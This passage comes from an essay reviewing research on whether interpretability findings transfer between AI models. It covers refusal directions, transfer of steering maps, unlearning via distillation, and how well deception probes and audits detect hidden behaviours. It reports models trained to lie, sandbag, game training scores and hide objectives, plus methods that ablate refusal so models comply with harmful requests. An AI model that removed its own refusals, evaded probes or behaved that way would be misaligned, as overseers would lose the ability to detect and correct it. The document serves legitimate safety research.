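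In these experiments, the teacher and student came from the same base model. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated questions. A Qwen student's counting accuracy rose from 27 percent to as much as 60 percent, while a student from another family, Nemotron, stayed at about 9 percent. The Qwen student could also sometimes count beyond the range the teacher had trained on. The best single steering vector that Dubiński and colleagues found did not produce this ability, so Blank and colleagues' explanation may not cover skills.

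### How much depends on a shared start?

Subliminal learning depends on the details of training. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, and mostly disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) also found that it was typically absent when all the weights were trained, but that penalizing changes to the model could bring it back.

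In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced subliminal learning in a small Pythia model while training all the weights, without such penalties. They also tested whether the teacher and student need a common origin. They counted a run as a clear transfer if the student gave the animal a higher probability than any of the control students did.

| Teacher and student | Runs with clear transfer | Median rise in those runs |
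|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer does not require the teacher and student to share starting weights, but in Pythia sharing them makes it much stronger. In OLMo, transfer was also much stronger when the teacher and student were the same model, but sharing only the starting weights helped no more than sharing only the training text. Many of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so these results may overstate how much would transfer in practice.

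When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for students from the same model as their teacher. But those probabilities include the ones for animal names, even if no animal appears in the text. In a related test, leaving 43 such tokens out of the comparison sharply reduced the transfer. A company that distills from probabilities can't rule out such a transfer by screening the training text.

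### Capabilities that the teacher only suppressed

Unlearning is training that aims to remove a capability, such as knowledge of how to make a weapon. A little further fine-tuning often brings the capability back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, asked whether a student model trained to copy only the unlearned model's outputs would still acquire the suppressed capability.

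Lee and colleagues' first experiment comes closest to a pure test of whether models that behave the same can differ internally. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained two students to match the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages. One student started as the bilingual model and the other started from random weights. Both learned to match the English-only model almost perfectly. But when the models were then fine-tuned on Korean, the student that started as the bilingual model learned it quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. The researchers found the same pattern with multiplication and division in place of Korean. The two students had the same target and nearly the same outputs, so the difference must have come from their starting weights.

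A company rarely has a model that never learned the unwanted capability. Lee and colleagues therefore suppressed Korean in the bilingual model with three standard unlearning methods, then distilled each resulting model into a network with random weights. In every case, the new network relearned Korean more slowly than its teacher.

Starting from random weights takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. They replaced each weight *w* with (1 − α)*w* + αβ*n*, where *n* is random noise and β sets its size. With α = 0.6, the student keeps 40 percent of each old weight. Larger values of α made relearning slower, but the repair took longer. At its strongest, the method produced a model as resistant to relearning as one trained from scratch without the unwanted data, using 60 to 80 percent as much computation.

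The method worked less well on hazardous knowledge about biology and hacking in Gemma-2-2B. It slowed relearning but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by almost 5 percent, and some other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled for too short a time.

A student model trained to copy a teacher's outputs may sometimes also pick up information about the teacher's internals. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), the teacher was a simple classifier that had memorized its training examples. A student trained on the teacher's exact scores for some of these examples also did better than chance on others the student had never seen, because the scores revealed something about the teacher's weights.

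### Where D's weights came from

Distillation can thus lose a mechanism that auditors have verified, pass on a trait that nobody looked for, or drop a capability that the teacher had only suppressed. Which of these is likely depends largely on D's starting weights. D is more likely to inherit A's refusal mechanism, along with any unwanted trait or suppressed capability, if it starts with half of A's layers than if it starts from random weights.

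In both cases, the auditors would have to find D's own refusal direction and ablate it. If D began with A's layers, they could start with the layer copied from the one where they found *r*. If D began from random weights, they would have to search every layer and consider that D might refuse in some other way. Lee and colleagues' two students gave nearly identical outputs, so the auditors might not be able to tell from behavioral tests which weights D started from. The company should therefore record how D was initialized.

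## Models trained separately

If S resembles A internally, the reason must be similar training text, a similar design or the task itself. The auditors can't use A's direction *r* on S unchanged. The matching direction may be in another layer, as Trott's comparison of seeds suggests, and it may have a different number of entries.

A fitted map between the two models' activations, like the one Duan used to repair probes, might solve this problem. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this idea in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, and the results were much better than one might expect for unrelated models.

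### Carrying a direction through a map

The test used 11 open chat models from five families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral), with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model can be the source of a tool or its target, which makes 110 ordered pairs. For each pair, Armstrong and colleagues did the following:

1. Run the same prompts through both models and record each model's activations at the last token.
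2. Fit a linear map that predicts the target's activations from the source's. This step uses no labels, such as which prompts are harmful.
3. Build a tool in the source, with labels, and send it through the map.
4. Use the carried tool on the target and compare it with a tool built in the target itself.

They transferred three tools between models. The first was a refusal direction, computed from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The second was a correctness direction, which picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question by scoring the model's activations on each candidate answer. The third was a probe that distinguishes positive film reviews from negative ones.

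Their main measure is recovery, the share of the native tool's effect that the carried tool reproduces:

*R* = (*E*_carried − *E*₀) / (*E*_native − *E*₀).

For refusal, *E* is the share of harmless prompts that the target refuses under steering, and *E*₀ is the share it refuses without steering. Suppose S refuses 2 percent of harmless prompts without steering, 52 percent when steered with its own direction, and 29 percent when steered with A's. Recovery is then (29 − 2)/(52 − 2), or 54 percent.

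That is also the average that Armstrong and colleagues found with a map fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions from nine subjects. Other prompts gave very different results:

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal: recovery | Correctness, science questions: recovery | Correctness, common misconceptions: recovery | Sentiment: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
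| The same, plus prompts like those the tool works on | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Grade-school math questions only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| No map (a random direction) | 1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

The targets' own sentiment probes averaged 89.5 percent. Negative recovery means that the direction chose answers worse than the model does without it.

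For refusal, the added prompts in the second row were 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions, but 16 of each were enough to reach 102 percent recovery. Armstrong and colleagues repeated this smaller version five times for each pair with fresh prompts, and 97 percent of the 500 runs recovered at least 80 percent, while the worst recovered 44 percent. Recovery above 100 percent comes partly from a difference in how they scaled the activations, and doesn't mean that the carried direction is better than the native one. When they averaged over all steering strengths instead of using one per target, recovery with the full set of added prompts was 95 percent.

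Model size and family made little difference once the map included harmful prompts. A direction from the 1-billion-parameter Llama worked on the 70-billion-parameter Llama with 101 percent recovery, and refusal recovery was 102 percent both within and across families.

Removing refusal took more work. Armstrong and colleagues ablated the direction in every layer of the target, but a direction found halfway through the source may not match the target's early and late layers. A single carried direction recovered 82 percent of the effect of ablating the target's own direction, while a separate map and direction for each layer recovered 101 percent. With the layer-specific directions, the targets refused 9 percent of harmful prompts, compared with 8 percent using their own directions and 86 percent without ablation.

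### Coverage

Armstrong and colleagues attribute these differences to what they call coverage. A map can learn how two models correspond only along directions in which its prompts vary. Math questions differ in many ways, but none is a harmful request, so a map fitted on them has no examples of how harmfulness in one model corresponds to harmfulness in the other.

They measure this with a score that needs no labels from the target. Find the axes along which the source's activations vary on the map's prompts. Let *a*ᵢ be the tool's component along axis *i*, and *s*ᵢ the total squared variation of the prompts along it. The fitting method has a penalty λ that keeps the map from relying on weak evidence, and this shrinks each component of the tool by the factor *f*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ/(*s*ᵢ + λ). The coverage score is the share of the tool's length that remains:

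*c* = √(Σ(*f*ᵢ*a*ᵢ)²) / √(Σ*a*ᵢ²).

In the toy model, the first number tracks harmfulness and the second tracks prompt length. Suppose that harmful requests also tend to be longer, so that the refusal direction before scaling is (4, 3), with magnitude 5. A company fits a map with λ = 1 on math questions that vary in length but not in harmfulness, with *s*₁ = 0 and *s*₂ = 99. The factors are 0 and 0.99, so the map removes the harmfulness component and leaves (0, 2.97), which makes *c* 2.97/5, or 0.59. If S is a rotated copy of A, the carried direction is 53 degrees from S's own refusal direction.

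Now the company adds four prompts of average length, two with a harmfulness of 1.5 and two with −1.5. This raises *s*₁ to 4 × 1.5² = 9 and the first factor to 0.9. The direction becomes (3.6, 2.97), *c* rises to 0.93, and the carried direction is less than 3 degrees off.

The paper includes a proof that this is how a linear map has to behave. If the two models' activations correspond linearly on the prompts in question, the expected angle θ between the carried and native tools satisfies

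sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − *c*²).

The number κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. It is large if the correspondence between them shrinks the tool much more than it shrinks other directions. In the toy example κ is 1, because a rotation doesn't shrink any direction.

The results fit the theory well. For refusal, the math-only map had average coverage of 0.46 and recovery of 2 percent. The map fitted on ordinary questions had coverage of 0.88, and adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts raised it to 0.97. Across all maps, refusal runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99 percent on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4 percent.

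The prompts used to fit the map have to resemble the tool's inputs in form as well as subject. The ordinary questions included 600 from the science test, yet the correctness direction recovered only 16 percent on that test. The direction is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer, but the map was fitted on questions alone.

Coverage doesn't explain why some pairs of models do better than others with the same map. When the map was fitted on ordinary questions, average refusal recovery ranged from 12 percent with Qwen2.5-7B as the target to 81 percent with Gemma-2-2B, and the coverage score did not predict how the pairs ranked. A company can use the score to check whether its prompts are suitable, but not whether A and S correspond.

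### Earlier failures

*Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. The researchers fitted maps for 20 pairs of models on either factual questions or arithmetic problems, and scored them by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a map no better than always guessing the average. A map fitted on factual questions scored 0.34 on new factual questions but −3.83 on arithmetic, and one fitted on arithmetic scored 0.26 on arithmetic and −1.73 on factual questions. The paper concluded that different kinds of reasoning occupy separate parts of a model's activation space, and that each kind needs its own map.

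The newer experiments support a simpler explanation, that the earlier maps failed because researchers used them on material unlike their training data. Maps fitted on one of nine subjects again failed on the others, with an average *R*² of −1.94. But a single map fitted on all nine subjects averaged 0.47, almost equal to the 0.48 of the nine specialized maps. If each subject needed its own map, the combined one should have done much worse. This evidence is convincing, but it also means that nobody should expect a map to work on a new kind of prompt. A map fitted on eight subjects scored −0.62 on the ninth.

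*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) is a harder case for the coverage account. Emergent misalignment is bad behavior that spreads beyond the subject a model was fine-tuned on. Syed fine-tuned four small models from different families on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. The fine-tuned models often put code in answers to questions unrelated to programming. For each model, Syed computed a misalignment direction by subtracting the original model's average activations from the fine-tuned model's. Steering against this direction reduced the number of answers containing code by between 21 and 51, out of 115 answers.

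Syed then used a linear map to transfer each direction into the other three models. In 6 of the 12 pairs, the transferred direction reduced the count by 13 to 46. A random direction of equal length had at least half as much effect in all six of those pairs, and a direction at right angles to the transferred one did in five. There is therefore little evidence that the transferred directions reduced the count by acting on misalignment.

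Armstrong and colleagues mention this result but don't apply their coverage score to it. Low coverage could explain why the carried directions were no better than random ones. Syed fitted each map on only 115 prompts and in the last layer, where maps between models are hard to fit. In Armstrong and colleagues' tests, a map fitted on 600 mixed prompts had an *R*² of 0.27 halfway through the network and 0.03 in the last layer. If Syed fitted the maps only on the original models' activations, the maps also had no examples of the change that fine-tuning caused, which the direction describes.

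Coverage can't explain why the random directions worked. In Llama, Qwen and Ministral, random directions had almost no effect when they were as long as the model's own misalignment direction, but a large effect when they were as long as the carried direction. The most likely reason is the size of the push, since the carried directions may have been so long that pushing that far in any direction disrupted the model. Disruption also counts as success on this measure, because anything that stops a model from writing code lowers the count. A random push is much less likely to make a model politely refuse a harmless request, which is what Armstrong and colleagues measured. Repeating Syed's experiment with more prompts and a fixed push size would show whether a misalignment direction can carry over at all.

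Armstrong and colleagues also discuss two studies that are easier to reconcile with theirs. In 2025, Oozeer and colleagues transferred steering vectors for refusal and for removing backdoors (hidden behaviors that a trigger sets off) between models with up to 3 billion parameters. They fitted their maps on each task's own data, so the coverage account predicts their success. In 2026, Agarwal reported that transferred steering works for most concepts but gets worse in models below about 1.7 billion parameters. Armstrong and colleagues found no decline in their two smallest target models, where refusal recovery was 97 and 102 percent.

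Agarwal's main result is weak evidence either way. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that, over 20 pairs of models, directions carried over from another model succeeded 71.0 percent of the time, the target models' own directions 68.0 percent, and a baseline 65.7 percent. The difference between the carried directions and the targets' own was not statistically significant, and matching the targets' own directions shows little when those directions barely beat the baseline.

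The choice of layers can matter as much as the choice of prompts. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) compares ways of matching the layers of two models before using a direction from one to switch off refusal in the other. With a method that learns which layers correspond, a direction from the 1-billion-parameter Llama made a 3-billion-parameter Llama comply with 89 percent of harmful requests, compared with 2 percent when layers were matched by relative depth. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the learned method reached 20 percent and matching by relative depth reached 52 percent. A company that fails to carry *r* into S might have matched the wrong layers.

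### Does a working tool mean a shared mechanism?

Armstrong and colleagues take the 102 percent result for refusal as evidence that the models' refusal mechanisms correspond, but it is weaker evidence than it looks.

A map from the source model's activations to the target's, fitted on harmful and harmless prompts, captures where each kind of prompt lies in the target's activations. Researchers compute a refusal direction as the difference between a model's average activations on the two kinds of prompt. Applying the map to the source's difference therefore gives a direction close to the target's own. This should happen whenever the source's activations distinguish the two kinds, whether or not the source uses the distinction to refuse.

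The runs with Mistral-7B as the source come close to testing this. Mistral refused only 9 percent of harmful prompts, so Armstrong and colleagues excluded it as a target for refusal but kept it as a source. It supplied the direction in 50 of the 500 runs with 16 prompts of each kind. Only about 15 of the 500 fell short of 80 percent recovery, so most of Mistral's runs must have succeeded. Since Mistral rarely refuses, these runs probably transferred a representation of harmfulness rather than a mechanism for refusing.

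The lower figure, 54 percent, may be better evidence of similarity. That map was fitted without the added harmful prompts, so it depended on how the two models represent ordinary questions, and random directions sent through the same map recovered nothing. This suggests that separately trained models arrange much of what they represent in similar ways, though it doesn't show how they use those representations.

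*Functional Alignment Can Mislead* is a more general warning.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) attached other networks to image classifiers through a learned layer. The combination could work even when the attached network had learned a different task on a different kind of data, and even when clustered random noise replaced that network. A learned connection can therefore create a match between systems that have little in common. Armstrong and colleagues' maps are less open to this objection because they weren't trained to make steering succeed.

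Even if two models share a direction, different parts of each model may write to it, and the direction may depend on different information in each. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) looks for the attention heads whose output lines up with a general refusal direction. In Llama and Qwen models, the most closely aligned heads were in the last fifth of the network. In a Gemma model, they were spread from about an eighth of the way through to just past the middle. Refusal directions transfer well between these three families, so a successful transfer doesn't show that the same circuit produces the refusals.

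Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied what information a model's refusals depend on. The experiments used pairs of similar requests that a model judges differently on moral grounds. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from one request's run into the other's, but only along directions that represent moral content, and measured how much of the effect of copying the full activations remained.

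| | OLMo-3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on moral judgment, copying moral content | 66% | 79% |
| Effect on refusal, copying moral content | 24% | 85% |
| Effect on refusal, copying one harm direction | 33% | 59% |

In OLMo, copying more moral content changed the model's judgments but affected refusal no more than a single cue for harm did. Llama's refusals depended on moral content more broadly. This difference also affected the result of ablating the refusal direction, which left OLMo's accuracy on moral questions almost unchanged but lowered Llama's from 75 to 60 percent. The samples were small, with 42 pairs of requests for OLMo, and the result for a Qwen model was inconclusive.

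If A is like OLMo and S is like Llama, refusal could run through a single direction in each, and they could still refuse different requests for different reasons. A reasoning model might differ further. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that argued for refusing into GPT-OSS-20B's answers, the model refused 7 out of 7 harmless requests. When the inserted reasoning argued for complying, the model answered 6 of 10 harmful ones. None of the 11 models Armstrong and colleagues studied reasons at length before answering, so their results don't show whether a carried direction would still control refusal in a model that does.

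Steering can't settle these questions because it tests only what the target does once the direction is active. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) reports that refusal vectors found by different methods act through similar circuits, which contain about 10 percent of a model's connections. So when the company steers S with A's direction, the resulting refusals probably come from S's own circuit.

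A tool that only reads activations may also pick up information that the target model doesn't use. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) trained probes on one model to predict whether its answers would be correct, then tested them on other models. The probes were right 66 percent of the time, not much better than the 63 percent from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information they relied on changed only 1.5 to 5.5 percent of the models' answers. Armstrong and colleagues' correctness direction transferred far better, but they used it only to choose among answers, not to change what a model wrote. Their result is evidence that the models represent correctness in corresponding ways, but it doesn't show that the models rely on this representation when they answer.

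Researchers can compare individual attention heads across models that share starting weights. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of one Qwen model on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads in each copy by their contribution to its misalignment direction, and three heads were in the top five of all three copies. Swapping those heads' outputs between copies reproduced most of their effect. Researchers can't run this test on A and S, because no particular head in S corresponds to a given head in A.

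A finding about one model may not hold for another even when both started from the same weights. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), ablating a misalignment direction taken from a model trained on insecure code made a medical-advice model from the same base more misaligned. Two directions can have the same name because researchers computed them the same way, even though the models learned different things.

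### What a map saves

A map saves the company no work in checking A's refusal finding on S. Armstrong and colleagues point out that anyone with 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts can run them through the target model and compute its refusal direction directly. In their tests, this recovered 97 percent of the native effect, compared with 103 percent for a direction carried over with the same prompts. The auditors should therefore find and test S's own direction, as they would for D. If it works, they have shown that the claim is true of S, but showing that S refuses for the same reasons as A would take experiments like Reblitz-Richardson's on both models.

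A map is more useful for tools that need many labels. On the science questions, the carried correctness direction was as useful as about 25 labeled questions in the target, while a method that used only the target's unlabeled activations did worse than no tool. A sentiment probe carried with 10 unlabeled reviews was 9 points more accurate than a new probe trained on 10 labeled ones. If experts had spent weeks labeling examples for one of A's probes, the company could avoid repeating much of that work by carrying the probe over to S, although it would still need some labeled examples to check the probe's error rate.

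Armstrong and colleagues didn't test sparse autoencoders or circuits. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transferred autoencoders from small models to larger ones as a starting point for further training, which could halve the compute needed to train the larger model's autoencoder. Some of their steering vectors didn't transfer. A vector meant to make Gemma-2-2B work with Bulgarian succeeded 31 percent of the time when built in that model, but only 1 percent when transferred from the 9-billion-parameter version. Vectors for languages that are common in web text transferred better, which is what we would expect from the coverage account if the maps between models were trained on little Bulgarian text.

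More elaborate tools may lose more when transferred to another model. *VERS* (2026) describes a tool that, like the one Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used on Claude, turns activations into sentences and then rebuilds the activations from those sentences. On the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the researchers built it for, the rebuilt activations kept 63 percent of the original variation. When the tool was applied to larger Qwen3 models through a map, they kept 33 to 39 percent, and the sentences contained little that was specific to the larger model. By contrast, a simple steering direction from the same small model still shortened the reasoning of a 235-billion-parameter model.

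In all these cases, someone has to choose prompts that cover what the tool detects. This is easy for refusal, because anyone can write a harmful request, but much harder for a dangerous behavior that nobody has yet seen in a model.

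## Whether a finding of absence can be inherited

The auditors also found that A contains no circuit for deception. This is harder to show than that refusal runs through *r*, which took only one direction that passed their tests. They would have to rule out every set of components on every input. A model with only 1,000 components has more than 10³⁰⁰ such sets, and a deceptive circuit might be active only on prompts that nobody tried.

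"No circuit for deception" could mean that the auditors proved no such circuit exists, that they searched and found none, or that they ran a single detector, such as a probe, and it never fired. Finding nothing is only as convincing as the search. A single detector that never fires is weak evidence, because it might be broken. After the toy model's quarter turn, its frozen probe never fired, even on harmful requests. If it had been a deception probe, its operators would have seen the result they hoped for even if the model was deceptive.

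A company can test a refusal probe by sending the model a harmful request. To test a deception probe on A the same way, the company would need an example of A deceiving someone, and the auditors found none.

### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose that 2 percent of models like A have a deceptive circuit. The auditors' search finds the circuit in 80 percent of the models that have one, and it raises a false alarm in 5 percent of those that don't. These numbers are only illustrative. Out of 10,000 models, we would expect:

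| | Search finds something | Search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive circuit | 160 | 40 |
| No deceptive circuit | 490 | 9,310 |

The search finds nothing in 9,350 models, and 40 of them have the circuit. A clean audit therefore lowers the risk from 2 percent to about 0.4 percent. In general, if *p* is the risk before the audit, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the risk after a clean audit is

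*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

The detection rate matters much more here than the false-alarm rate. If the search caught only 40 percent of deceptive circuits, a clean audit would leave a 1.3 percent risk. If it instead raised false alarms in 20 percent of harmless models, the risk would be 0.5 percent.

Now the company fine-tunes A to make F. Suppose this training never removes a deceptive circuit, and has a 1 percent chance of adding one to a model that has none. F's risk is then 0.43 + 99.57 × 0.01, or about 1.4 percent. More than two thirds of that risk comes from training after the audit. If the company fine-tuned the model ten times in a row, with the same 1 percent chance each time, the risk would reach 10 percent, five times the risk before the audit.

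The auditors could also search F, but if their search missed a circuit in A, the same search would probably miss it in F. A second clean audit would then leave a risk of about 0.7 percent, compared with 0.3 percent if the two searches' misses were independent.

All these results depend on the 80 percent detection rate, which someone has to measure. A rate measured on one kind of model might not hold for A, or might hold for A but not for F.

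### Searching for planted behaviors

To measure a detection rate, researchers need models known to have something to find, so they train hidden behaviors into models and ask others to look for them. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective of gaming its training scores. In another exercise, access to outputs alone wasn't enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

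Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a detection rate, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviors. One behavior is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and another is giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues taught half of the models their behavior through sample conversations and half through documents describing it, then trained all of them not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

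An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the model's behavior at the end of each run. It identified the behavior in 35.5 percent of runs using only ordinary chat and in 58 percent with the best tool. With that tool, a second model wrote many text fragments for the audited model to continue outside the chat format, where a model may reveal things it has learned to hide in conversation.

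The audited model's training mattered at least as much as the tool. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51 percent of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, compared with 22 percent on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. With a detection rate of 22 percent, the clean audit in the example above would lower the risk only from 2 percent to 1.6 percent.

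Interpretability tools raised the agent's success rate from 40 to 47 percent on average on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered its performance on models with the stronger training against confessing. A company that had measured its tools on the easy models would have put too much trust in a clean result on the others.

Sometimes the tool picked up the evidence, but the auditing agents failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder showed active features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. When auditors find nothing, their data may still contain evidence of the mechanism.

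These success rates may underestimate how well a real audit would do, since a more capable agent might make better use of the tools. They could also be too high, because the agent knew that each model had a hidden behavior and had ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that behaviors planted by narrow fine-tuning, as these were, may leave clearer traces than behaviors that develop gradually over a model's training. And because every model had a hidden behavior, the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a model without one.

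Newer tools may do better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their tool for turning activations into sentences to auditing agents investigating one deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without the tool, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

### Probes for deception

A company could also run a deception probe on everything a model writes. The best-known probe is from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), who reported that it caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73 percent.

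The bigger problem is that deception takes many forms. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations in deceptive role-playing scenarios. They then tested it on two other datasets about concealing insider trading and one about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The probe's AUC was 0.87 and 0.71 on the insider-trading sets and 0.61 on sandbagging, not far above chance.

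Probes that Yoo and Skapars trained directly on the new datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the model's activations did separate honest from deceptive answers. The role-play probe had learned a direction that partly tracked features of the role-playing scenarios. When they restricted the probe to between 8 and 15 well-chosen axes of the activation space, training on role-play alone worked almost as well as training on the new dataset. But they needed labeled examples of the new kind of deception to choose those axes. When a language model chose the axes from examples of the role-play data instead, the AUC rose to 0.88 on the harder insider-trading set but only to 0.66 on sandbagging.

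In this experiment, the probe failed on new kinds of deception in the same network it came from, so a deception probe can be unreliable on A even before anyone applies it to a successor.

Building a separate probe for each kind of deception may not solve this. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the probe built for one kind of deception was among the three best at detecting it in only 8 of 16 cases. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes earlier detectors that often failed on new types of lie, particularly when nothing in the transcript revealed the lie.

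Most of this evidence comes from models that researchers told to lie, but Cooney and colleagues also trained models to lie. One of these models believed the user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The table shows the detectors' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies they caught and the share of honest answers they did not flag. Guessing would score 0.5.

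| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe built by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Cooney and colleagues trained new detectors for every model, so the method itself worked less well, and the failures did not come from reusing old detectors. For the "did you lie?" probe, fine-tuning seems to be the cause, because the probe scored 0.85 on models that were instructed to keep the same secret about gender. The other two detectors also did badly on those models, so they may be poor at detecting this kind of lie. The alarm threshold was also part of the problem, since the first probe's AUC fell less steeply, from 0.91 to 0.75.

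A language model that read the trained models' written reasoning scored 0.82. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

Cooney and colleagues had a good reason for doing so. A model that says something false is lying only if it believes otherwise, and a fine-tuned model might have come to believe the falsehood or be repeating it by rote. To include a model in the test, researchers have to show what it believes, and they point out that this is already a form of lie detection. The test can therefore contain only lies that someone can detect in at least one setting, so any detection rate measured this way leaves out the lies that an auditor should worry about most.

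*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports much better results. A probe trained on one family of models detected lies in two other families with an average AUC of 0.93. The average fell to 0.82 when the instructions to lie also took a different form. But the models had at most 7 billion parameters, and in these tests they lied because a prompt told them to. Cooney and colleagues' detectors also worked well on lies of that kind, and improved as models became more capable. *Rift* therefore gives little reason to expect success in detecting deception that a model learned in training.

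Cooney and colleagues find it plausible that lie detectors will help as one auditing tool among many. But they think current methods are far from supporting claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95 percent confidence. The auditors made this kind of claim about A.

### Could a better understanding of the model settle it?

Looking inside a model is appealing because a deceptive AI could say whatever its overseers want to hear, while faking its internal processing seems much harder. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025), Anthropic's chief executive wrote that recent breakthroughs had given the field a real chance of success. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, once believed it offered a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He now rejects this in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025),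 arguing that people notice the flaws of behavioral tests but overlook equally deep flaws in interpretability. Interpretability tools make errors even on models that aren't trying to hide anything.

Findings of absence are one of Nanda's main examples. Researchers can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis, but to prove that a model has no deceptive circuit, they would have to know they hadn't missed one. Nanda asks whether they would need to understand 90%, 99%, or 99.99% of the model.

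One commenter on the post suggested that researchers could get around this if they understood 99.9 percent of a model, by building a system from the part they understood and leaving out the rest, along with any deceptive circuit in it. Another commenter agreed in principle but said that existing explanations account for perhaps 20 to 50 percent of the tiny parts of models they try to explain. Another objection was that what people currently call understanding can miss a lot. A sparse autoencoder may reconstruct activations well even though its features don't mean quite what researchers think, so a system built from those features could still contain the circuit.

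Another reply was that nobody needs to list everything in the model, and that it would be enough to know whether deception is low and falling from one generation to the next, or high and rising. This more modest goal depends on the detector working equally well on each generation. If the detector gets worse at detecting deception, the measured level will fall even if the real level doesn't. Asked about the high accuracy of early deception probes, Nanda replied that it would be shocking if probes ever gave more than 99 percent confidence on unfamiliar material in new generations of models.

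The discussion also covered models that keep learning after release, whose interpretations could quickly become outdated. One answer was that this would happen only if the later training used a sizeable fraction of the model's total training compute, and that researchers would then have the resources to rebuild their tools. Duan's experiments are evidence against the first part of that answer, because small LoRA fine-tunes harmed about half of the frozen probes. The second part is more plausible for probes that anyone can retrain from labeled prompts, but for deception those labels are hard to produce.

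Nanda doesn't conclude that researchers should give up on interpretability, which can add evidence whose errors differ from those of behavioral tests. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a second method also catches 80 percent of deceptive circuits, with 5 percent false alarms, and its misses are independent of the first method's. If both find nothing, the risk falls from 0.4 percent to 0.09 percent. Repeating the first method would reduce the risk much less.

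The large company teams have also moved away from trying to explain whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how their team at Google DeepMind gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on safety problems and measure its progress by experiment. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team used to aim for a full account of a model's components and their interactions. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words.

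A complete account of how A works would be the natural basis for saying that it has no deceptive circuit. The auditors don't have one, so they have to rely on searches. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

### Why presence is easier to carry over

The auditors can recheck the refusal finding on F with little effort because they know what to look for. To recheck the absence finding, they would have to search F as thoroughly as they searched A, because they have nothing specific to look for.

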